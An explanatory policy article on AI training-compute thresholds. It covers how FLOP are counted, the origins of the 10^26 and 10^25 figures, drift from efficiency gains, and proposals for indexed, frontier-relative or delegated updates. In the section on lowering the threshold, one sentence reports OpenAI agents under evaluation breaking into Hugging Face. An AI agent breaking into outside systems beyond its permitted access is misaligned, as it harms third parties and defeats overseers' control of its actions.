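# Compute thresholds that update: how AI rules can keep a computing cut-off meaningful

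## What is a compute threshold, and why does a fixed one change its meaning?

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer falls under a legal duty. The duty may be to notify a government, test the model for dangerous abilities or protect it from theft. The United States introduced the first such threshold in October 2023, at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union adopted one at 10^25 the following year. Both thresholds are fixed, meaning the number stays the same until someone amends it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computation, and they also keep using more of it, so the group of models above a fixed threshold changes over time.

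### Counting the operations

These models consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which the law firm Cravath (2026) defines as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or multiplication.

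FLOP measure a quantity of computation, not a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at that rate, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The two measures are easy to confuse. A 2024 KSL news story, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, gave the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second instead of 10^26 operations in total. The American order also had a separate speed threshold for computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

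For language models, a short formula gives the total. These models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. It then runs backward through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. Six operations per parameter per token gives

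C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example because Meta published both inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure that Meta reports and puts the model at almost four times the European threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare the estimate with a detailed count that includes the extra work of processing long texts. The detailed count came to 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. They also describe a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed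 achieved. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, which is close enough for most models but not for one near the threshold.

A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so N should include only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

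Definitions also differ on which operations count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data, partly because later refinement usually added about 1% more compute when they wrote. A recital of the EU AI Act also includes refinement and the generation of artificial training data. The choice matters more now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on stages after pre-training.

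### Why lawmakers chose this measure

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before training begins. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, and developers plan it closely, so they can estimate the compute in advance. This matters for rules such as a duty to guard a model against theft, which is most useful if it starts before the model exists. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is something to test. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that a developer is less likely to cross a compute threshold by accident than a capability threshold.

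Training compute is also easy to check. A regulator needs only a few figures, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm their use without seeing how the model works. Lawyers also value the clarity of a single number. Cravath argues that if a rule applies only to certain models, a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers too unsure whether the rule covers them.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, using a chip rental price that they call optimistic. The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) puts the cost of a 10^26 run close to or above $100 million. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model.

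Finally, compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as more compute goes into it, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold, and changes nothing else, should therefore expect a weaker model.

Compute is only a rough guide to risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations from compute to prediction error, from error to capability, and from capability to risk. Errors may shrink smoothly while the ability to do a particular task appears suddenly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, including who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that any threshold divides developers sharply into two groups, even though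 most risks vary continuously.

For these reasons Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an "initial filter". When a model crosses the threshold, it should come to the regulator's attention and its developer should have to examine it. The results should decide which safeguards the model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, takes the same view. EU law largely follows this pattern, since the developer of a model above the threshold may still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

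The computer scientist Sara Hooker has objected that there is "no clear scientific support" for using such a measure as a proxy for risk, as KSL reported. The objection is strongest against a threshold that determines which safeguards a developer must adopt. It is weaker against one that determines who must file a report, but it still applies. A reporting threshold is useful only while most of the models that deserve attention are above it and most of the rest are below, and that can change over time.

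### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The higher figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers must report and to update that definition regularly (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary set a definition, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler interpret the general threshold as an attempt to cover the next generation of models, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large. *Frontier AI Regulation* also uses 10^26 as an example of a level below which a blanket exemption might be safe. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Californian legislators had already borrowed the figure for Senate Bill 1047, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million,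 but the governor vetoed the bill.

The lower figure comes from the EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, a class with extra duties. The origin of this number is less certain, but Erben and colleagues think the drafters probably wanted to cover models as capable as the most advanced of the time. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the training of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25, which fits that explanation.

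The tenfold gap between the two figures therefore reflects different aims more than a disagreement about danger. American officials wanted to cover models just beyond the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at a given time, while European legislators wanted to cover models at the frontier itself. Each figure made sense for the models of 2023 and early 2024.

### Two kinds of drift

The first kind of drift comes from algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If this requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a model trained with compute T after t years performs as well as one trained with T × g^t at the start. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates of g from 3 to 60. Even if g is 3, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP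 after two years would match one trained with nearly 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

Meta's smaller Llama model, Llama 3.1 70B, shows the effect. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. In Meta's tests, it scored 68.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 64.5 for a January 2024 version of GPT-4. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 46.7 against 41.4. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4 models of that period used a little over 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so about six months later Meta matched or passed a model well above the threshold with less than a third of the compute.

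The comparison has limits. GPT-4 still scored higher on some tests, including the programming test HumanEval (86.6 to 80.5). Meta also used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones, so some of the 70B model's ability came from computation that the formula does not count toward its total. Even so, regulators would face a model below the threshold that could do some of what had recently required crossing it.

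The second kind of drift comes from growing compute budgets. The compute used to train leading models has risen four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that once captured a few exceptional models ends up capturing many ordinary ones. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 more that it thought were probably below but could not rule out. These counts are approximate because many developers publish too little to calculate compute directly, and Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The number is clearly rising, though, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

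The American threshold also became outdated quickly. About a year after Heim and Koessler found no officially reported model above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's list included xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Chips also perform more operations per dollar than they used to. As smaller companies become able to afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold becomes less useful for exempting them from the rules.

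Algorithmic progress leaves increasingly capable models below a fixed threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Larger budgets put more models above it that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise it. The count also leaves out computation done when a model is used, such as long reasoning before it answers, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. This gap has little to do with where the threshold is set.

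### Four remedies

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four ways to deal with drift. An index and a frontier-relative rule both create a self-updating threshold, which changes without a new official decision. Delegated revision and capability tests rely on someone's judgment in each case. All four give developers less certainty than a fixed number in the statute, which they can look up and expect to be the same next year.

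- An indexed threshold follows a published measurement by means of a formula. If the compute needed for a given performance halved in a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 5 × 10^24, much as some sums of money in US law follow the consumer price index.
- A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of the largest training run, or a rank among the largest runs. One-tenth of Grok-3's estimated compute would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B used; Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a rank instead, and labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute at its release.
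- Delegated revision means that the legislature gives an agency the power to change the number, as the EU AI Act does for the European Commission.
- A capability test asks what a model can do, either in place of the compute threshold or alongside it. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* summarizes, US agencies use a classified assessment of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", and the text in the Federal Register leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

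## Should the threshold fall with efficiency or rise with the frontier?

The right direction depends on what the rule is for. If a legislature wants every developer whose model could carry out a serious cyberattack to protect that model from theft, the threshold has to fall as algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train such a model. If the legislature wants a regulator to examine the most advanced models first, while nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. Otherwise, the regulator will spend most of its time on models it already understands.

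If the threshold falls as training becomes more efficient, it stays tied to the same level of ability, and the number of covered models grows. A threshold that rises with the frontier covers the largest models, whatever they can do. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben and colleagues list this choice first among their open questions about setting and updating the EU threshold. They think the answer depends on the law's goals and cannot come from science alone.

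The law does not always make those goals clear. The EU AI Act aims at models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a group that changes over time, because the drafters would have named a date if they had meant the leading models at that date. On that reading, the threshold should follow the frontier. But the Act also tells the Commission to consider algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding, since more efficient hardware does not change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

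Arnold and Bernardo (2025), researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, want legislators to write the threshold's purpose into the statute. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments submitted in their own names, they suggest a clause that limits future updates. Their example would allow an agency to cover only "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or models that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. This clause still contains both purposes, so an agency would raise the threshold over time if it followed the first half and would probably lower it if it followed the second.

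### Three years under each rule

A short calculation shows how far apart the two rules take a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, the threshold that holds ability constant after t years is

T = 10^26 ÷ 2^(12t/h)

If the largest training run grows r-fold a year, the threshold that keeps its distance from the largest run is

T = 10^26 × r^t

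With h = 8 and r = 5, the results are:

| Years | Falling threshold (FLOP) | Rising threshold (FLOP) | Rising ÷ falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 14 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 200 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 2,800 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A study of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses that study. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, within the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

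The falling threshold is much more uncertain than the rising one. Across the interval for the halving time, it could end anywhere from 3.9 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a 45-fold range. Epoch AI's interval for the growth of training compute, four- to sixfold a year, changes the end of the rising threshold by a factor of only 3.4. Newer estimates of efficiency gains are also much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At tenfold, the falling threshold would reach 10^23 FLOP in three years. At the 60-fold rate in the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it would reach about 5 × 10^20 FLOP in the same time.

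The fivefold growth rate may also be too high for the recent past. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that draws on New York Times figures, gives nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, only about twice the estimate for Grok-3, released in February 2025. Developers keep most of these numbers secret, though, so there may be a larger run. If the largest run doubled each year, the rising threshold would end at 8 × 10^26. The two thresholds would still end about 180 times apart with an eight-month halving time, and 8,000 times apart with tenfold efficiency gains.

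After three years at the rates in the table, a developer could train a model with just under 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP and stay below the rising threshold. That model would perform like one trained at the start with 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP, or 2,800 times the compute that first triggered the duty. With a fixed threshold, a model just below the cut-off would perform like one trained at the start with only 23 times the original threshold.

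Cost favors the rising threshold. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If computing prices keep following that trend, Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP implies that after three years a run at the falling threshold would cost about $900,000 and one at the rising threshold about $2.6 billion. The falling threshold would soon reach start-ups and university laboratories, while the rising one would apply only to a few of the world's richest companies.

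### The case for lowering it

The argument for a falling threshold is that danger comes from what a model can do. A model that can break into a hospital's computers does not become safer when someone builds a larger one, or when twenty other developers can train one like it. Wider access may make the danger worse. The Epoch AI essay describes a scenario in which many people can copy efficiency gains. Soon after leading models become able to help novices make biological weapons, novices then have enough compute to train such models themselves.

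Until recently this argument was mostly about the future. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included some of the models that had advanced the frontier of capability, and a few used far less compute. McCandlish credited algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected them to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic had called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

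McCandlish added that a rule relying on 10^26 alone had not covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has an interest in how lawmakers see its efficiency, and the disclosure gives an upper bound for most models instead of a figure for each. But the company expects the lower threshold to cover more of its models than of most competitors', so the proposal would not obviously benefit it.

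One reply is that the same ability can become less dangerous over time. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. Defenders, as well as attackers, can use a model that finds software flaws, and society may learn to cope with an ability that was alarming at first. If that happens quickly enough, the right threshold for a given level of risk could stay where it is or even rise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly criticizes formulas that track efficiency alone for leaving out new protective measures.

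This reply has merit, but no one can count on adaptation until it has happened. Heim and Koessler also point out that malicious actors may become more numerous or more capable, which would offset some of the benefit. A threshold that falls with efficiency is therefore the cautious default for abilities that regulators already know are dangerous. The case for slowing its fall should rest on evidence about defenses against the particular danger.

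Old models pose a more technical problem. A model trained two years ago with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would have been below a threshold of 10^26. If the threshold has since fallen to 1.25 × 10^25, the model is now above it, even though the model and its abilities have not changed. Erben and colleagues warn that lowering the number could sweep in many such legacy models, and mention limits based on the date of development as a possible fix. Regulators would then apply the threshold that was in force when each model was trained. That would solve the problem for unchanged models, but regulators would have to decide when an update makes an old model a new one.

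Cost is the objection that gets the most political attention. In late November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold because it could burden smaller developers and help better-funded competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks noted that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models. That comparison assumes the leading models are the largest ones. If some frontier Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, the proposed threshold was more than a tenth of their compute.

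Lawmakers can also protect small developers without moving the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo recommend exempting chosen groups from all or some of the duties, because changing the threshold is often a poor way to relieve one kind of company. Anthropic's proposal similarly applies to large developers. But these exemptions conflict with part of the argument for a falling threshold, which is that a model's danger depends on its abilities, whoever has it. By that reasoning, a small company with a dangerous model needs the same precautions as a large one. Lawmakers who exempt small developers accept some risk in return for a lighter burden, just as they would by raising the threshold.

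### The case for raising it

Supporters of a rising threshold worry most about dangers that nobody has seen yet. Heim and Koessler divide models into those above, at and below the current frontier, and consider those above it the most important to cover because their dangerous abilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. Examining these few models first also gives a government some idea of what smaller models will be able to do later. However, a threshold this high is more likely to miss a risky model below it. Covering models below the frontier adds a margin of safety but puts many harmless models under the rules.

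Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 commentary, describes how a threshold could rise with the frontier. A regulator would set the threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and the expected compute of GPT-5, and developers would test every model above it for dangerous abilities. If tests at the GPT-5 level found none, the regulator could raise the threshold again before the next generation. Only a handful of large companies would ever have to comply. The commentary deliberately leaves open what should happen in the long run, when dangerous abilities spread to smaller models.

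The growing number of models above the threshold is another reason to raise it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projections for 2030 ranged from 61 models if investment stalled to 528 if it boomed. These figures include only models that are highly cited, state of the art or otherwise important, so the full count would be higher. Erben and colleagues forecast the number above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ranged from 25 models to 2,007. Such wide forecasts make it hard for a regulator to plan staffing. Its workload would be much easier to predict if the law covered a set number of leading models.

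The JRC study gives the fullest account of the reasons to lower or raise the threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Society's adaptation may be a reason to raise it, since a model that once seemed risky may become manageable, partly because other AI models help defend against it. The regulator's limited capacity and the cost of compliance for research institutions and smaller developers are also reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would raise it regularly in line with the growth of training compute. They would lower it only as a "last resort", after regulators have tried other ways to deal with abilities that spread to smaller models. One such way already exists in the EU, where the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

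The JRC study's preference rests on the view that training compute was growing faster than efficiency, which looks weaker now than it did in 2025. The study itself stressed how uncertain the measurements were. It also named two developments that could undermine its approach. Developers might keep improving existing models through later training stages that need little compute, or efficiency gains might overtake the growth of training runs. In the second case, the study said, regulators might have to lower the threshold. Epoch AI's essay now guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, while training compute has grown fivefold a year over the long run. It adds that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and McCandlish's account of the Claude models fits the same pattern. The question remains open because the essay's interval for efficiency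 gains includes rates well below fivefold, but the evidence has moved toward the case in which the JRC study would consider a lower threshold.

The same evidence weakens the claim that the largest models will show new dangers first. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. A threshold just below the largest run would have covered Grok 4 and could have missed equally capable models. Ranking models by compute identifies the developers with the largest training runs, who no longer reliably have the most capable models.

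Limited capacity is a weaker reason to raise the threshold than it first appears. A government can instead hire more evaluators or ask less of each developer, while a higher threshold leaves models unexamined. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that regulators accept more risk for society when they raise the threshold only because cheaper chips have brought more developers above it. That can be reasonable for an agency with twenty staff, but the agency should record it as a decision about resources, not as a finding that the models are safe.

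Adaptation supports a higher threshold only if someone has checked that it took place. The procedure in the Transformer commentary includes such a check, because it raises the threshold after tests have found nothing dangerous. Heim and Koessler likewise expect a precautionary threshold to rise as people understand the models better. A formula tied to the largest run includes no check, so the threshold would keep rising even after evaluators found a serious danger, and the rules would stop covering the models in which they found it. These arguments therefore favor raising the threshold in steps, after review, more than raising it automatically.

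### Two thresholds instead of one

Arnold and Bernardo warn that a single threshold can also fail in both directions at once. It may cover large models that have proved harmless and miss small ones that deserve attention. Moving the threshold either way fixes one error and makes the other worse. An obvious compromise is a low threshold for light duties, such as registration, and a high one for heavy duties, such as extensive testing and strict security.

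*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have required American developers of lower-compute models to register them and run standard tests. Developers of higher-compute models would have had to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. The article presents several thresholds as a way to match duties to the degree or kind of risk. Efficiency gains may require lower thresholds, while good defenses or a record of safe models may justify higher ones, and the article does not favor moving them permanently in one direction.

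Two fixed thresholds would not be enough. Suppose they are set at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and a dangerous ability first appears in a model just above the higher one. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer could reproduce that ability below the lower threshold in about 2.2 years. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, it would take about one year.

If the low threshold falls and the high one rises at the rates in the table, they will reach 4.4 × 10^23 and 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP after three years. A new model trained with 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run, would then trigger only the light duties. Yet it would perform like a model trained at the start with 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 200 times the original high threshold. For this model, the only protection the compromise adds to a single rising threshold is an entry in a register.

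Sorting duties by how heavy they are causes trouble because two expensive duties can need thresholds that move in opposite directions. Lengthy testing for unknown abilities belongs with a rising threshold, since its purpose is to study the newest models. Protection against theft belongs with a falling one when its purpose is to keep a known dangerous ability out of the wrong hands. Registration is cheap and can start at a low threshold. Arnold and Bernardo advise using separate definitions of covered models for different duties, which would let each duty's threshold move in the direction its purpose requires. Developers would have more thresholds to track, and some would learn only during planning which duties a new model would bring.

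The low threshold would need to trigger both registration and an inexpensive test for abilities that evaluators have already found dangerous in larger models, with stricter duties for any model that shows them. This could require many tests, since by May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP, 156 of which it considered notable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* judged a threshold below the frontier unwarranted at the time, because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. McCandlish's figures cast doubt on that judgment for models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They give no reason to think that a typical model of 10^23 FLOP is dangerous today, so a low threshold could reasonably start near 10^25 FLOP and fall from there.

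Adding more thresholds to the law would leave one conflict unresolved. If efficiency gains continue, a developer may eventually be able to train a model with a known dangerous ability for about a million dollars. Either that developer would have to pay for protection that only large companies have had to pay for so far, or the model would go without it.

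## How would a threshold that falls with algorithmic progress work?

A legislature that wants its threshold to stay at one level of ability can write the fall into the law as a formula:

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

Here T0 is the starting threshold, t is the time since a base date, and h is the time it takes the compute needed for a given performance to halve. The drafter has to make several choices before anyone can use the formula.

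### What the drafter has to choose

The base date should be when the starting threshold matched the ability that worries the legislature, which may be years before the law takes effect. Suppose a legislature adopts 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 because the figure seemed right in October 2023, when the US executive order introduced it. With an eight-month halving time, a formula that counts from October 2023 would put the threshold at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2027, about 29 times lower than if it counted from the date of adoption.

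The law also has to specify how to measure algorithmic progress, because it has no single rate. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives halving times for image-recognition models at several levels of accuracy. For models whose first guess is right for 60% of images, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months. At 80% accuracy it halved every 6.7 months, and at 88% every 0.67 months, or about 20 days. An index based on the 60% level would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 3.4 × 10^25 in a year, while one based on the 88% level would lower it to about 4 × 10^20. Drafters therefore have to specify the tests and the level of performance, or an average over many of them. It is a separate question whether any such estimate for language models is accurate enough for a law.

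Someone must then publish the measurement on time and by a stable method. Research groups such as Epoch AI already produce estimates, but they can change their methods or stop publishing, and a law that named one of them would give a private organization control over who has legal duties. A government agency could publish the measurement instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the government learn to measure frontier capabilities itself, though it would use the results for a different rule, to adjust the minimum share of compute that AI companies must devote to safety. Arnold and Bernardo advise legislators to choose a competent updater, give it enough resources and specify in advance which data it must consider.

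Frequent updates keep the threshold closer to the formula, but each change can be too small to matter. Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. With an eight-month halving time, a quarterly update would lower it by 23%. The two usual ways of counting training compute can differ by a factor of two, so a developer near the threshold might not know whether the change affected it. An annual update would lower the threshold by a more noticeable 65%, but just before each update the threshold would be 2.8 times the value given by the formula. Rounding to one significant figure makes the number easier to use, provided the agency calculates each update from the unrounded value so that rounding errors do not build up.

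Finally, the drafter can limit how far the threshold moves in one update and set a floor below which it never falls. Arnold and Bernardo argue that limits on updates reduce surprises for companies and reassure legislators who fear that a law about extreme risks will spread to ordinary chatbots, or to several orders of magnitude more models. If the law limits updates, it should specify whether any reduction beyond the limit carries over to the next year. Heim and Koessler would also let regulators override any automatic rule as they learn more about which models are risky.

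### A fixed schedule or new measurements each year

The legislature could choose h once and print the resulting thresholds in the statute. A developer planning a training run for 2030 could then look up the threshold in 2027, which is almost as much certainty as a fixed threshold gives. But any mistake in h would stay in the schedule, and the threshold's error would grow over time. If the law assumes eight months and the true figure is four, the threshold will be about 23 times too high after three years. To correct it, the legislature would have to amend the law, which the schedule was meant to avoid.

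The alternative is to recalculate the threshold from new measurements. The table below shows how this might work, using invented efficiency gains. The threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP, and the agency updates it every January. Each update can lower it by at most a factor of four, and any remaining reduction carries over to the next update. The agency rounds the result to one significant figure and never sets the threshold below 10^24 FLOP.

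| January | Efficiency gain in past year | Halving time (months) | Formula alone (FLOP) | Legal threshold (FLOP) | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | – | – | 10^26 | 10^26 | Starting value |
| 2028 | 3-fold | 7.6 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Formula |
| 2029 | 10-fold | 3.6 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | Fourfold limit |
| 2030 | 4-fold | 6 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 | Fourfold limit |
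| 2031 | 2-fold | 12 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 10^24 | Floor |

The limit lets developers plan for a worst case, since next year's threshold will be at least a quarter of this year's. But it also leaves some models outside the rules for a while. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2029 would have no extra duties, even though the model would be covered if the formula alone set the threshold. In 2030, the legal threshold would still be 2.4 times higher than the formula's result.

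New measurements can also change the estimates for earlier years. Suppose an agency has used a halving time of eight months for three years, which brings the threshold to 4.4 × 10^24, and a better study then finds that the true figure was twelve months. If the agency recalculates from the base date, the threshold rises to 1.25 × 10^25 and the rules no longer cover some models. If it applies the new rate only to future years, the threshold stays too low. A rule that the threshold may never rise would avoid such reversals, but it would make every overestimate of progress permanent.

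### Three proposals

One approach keeps the threshold fixed but adjusts for how efficient each developer's methods are. Under the 2023 executive order, for example, regulators could have treated 10^26 operations as the amount that a developer using standard methods needs to reach a worrying level of ability. A developer whose methods were five times as efficient would then have had to report a run of 2 × 10^25 operations. Unlike an index, this would not penalize a developer with outdated methods for its competitors' progress.

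Regulators would have to know how efficient each developer's methods are, which companies keep secret, and would have to revise the baseline as better methods became standard. Complicated rules are also harder to enforce, and a rule that only requires reports may not need this precision if it already covers the most powerful models. The case for a simpler rule was stronger when the most powerful models were also the largest. Anthropic has now trained leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a simple rule with that threshold can miss them.

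In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2024) would lower the threshold only under certain conditions. The Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP because nobody knew what larger models could do, not because of a known danger. If models of that size turned out to help people develop biological weapons, the threshold might have to fall as algorithms became more efficient. If they turned out to be harmless, or society learned to protect itself, cheaper access to them might not be a problem. Scharre also sees a case for leaving the threshold at 10^26. The report projects that leading models will be trained with 10^28 FLOP by the late 2020s, and that developers would then need about five more years to match them with 10^26.

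Scharre uses a halving time of 8.4 months and concludes that a model trained with 10^24 operations in 2028 will perform like one trained with 10^26 in 2024. At that rate, the compute needed falls to 1.9 × 10^24 operations after four years and to 10^24 about eight months later, so the comparison fits late 2028 best.

Scharre does not draft a rule, but a law could follow this reasoning by starting the index only after evaluators find a danger. The base date would then have to be the date the developer trained the dangerous model. If the developer trained it with 10^26 FLOP two years before the discovery, and the halving time is eight months, the threshold should start at 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise the threshold would miss equally dangerous models that other developers had since trained with less compute.

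The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The draft allows both thresholds to be lowered but gives no formula for doing so. An international technical body would propose changes, and the United States and China, the first members of its governing council, could each veto them. The head of the technical body could also change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

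This approach delegates revisions instead of tying the threshold to an index. It can respond faster than an annual formula, but a single government can reverse an emergency cut after a month. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have let a majority of a fifteen-member council keep the cut.

The emergency power is useful because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself. An index updated annually could take a year to reflect such a jump, and the fourfold limit in the table would then spread the response over two updates. The technical body would also have better evidence than most index publishers, because it could examine the code and data of runs between the two thresholds.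 MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the body could test new models in secure conditions to decide whether the thresholds should change.

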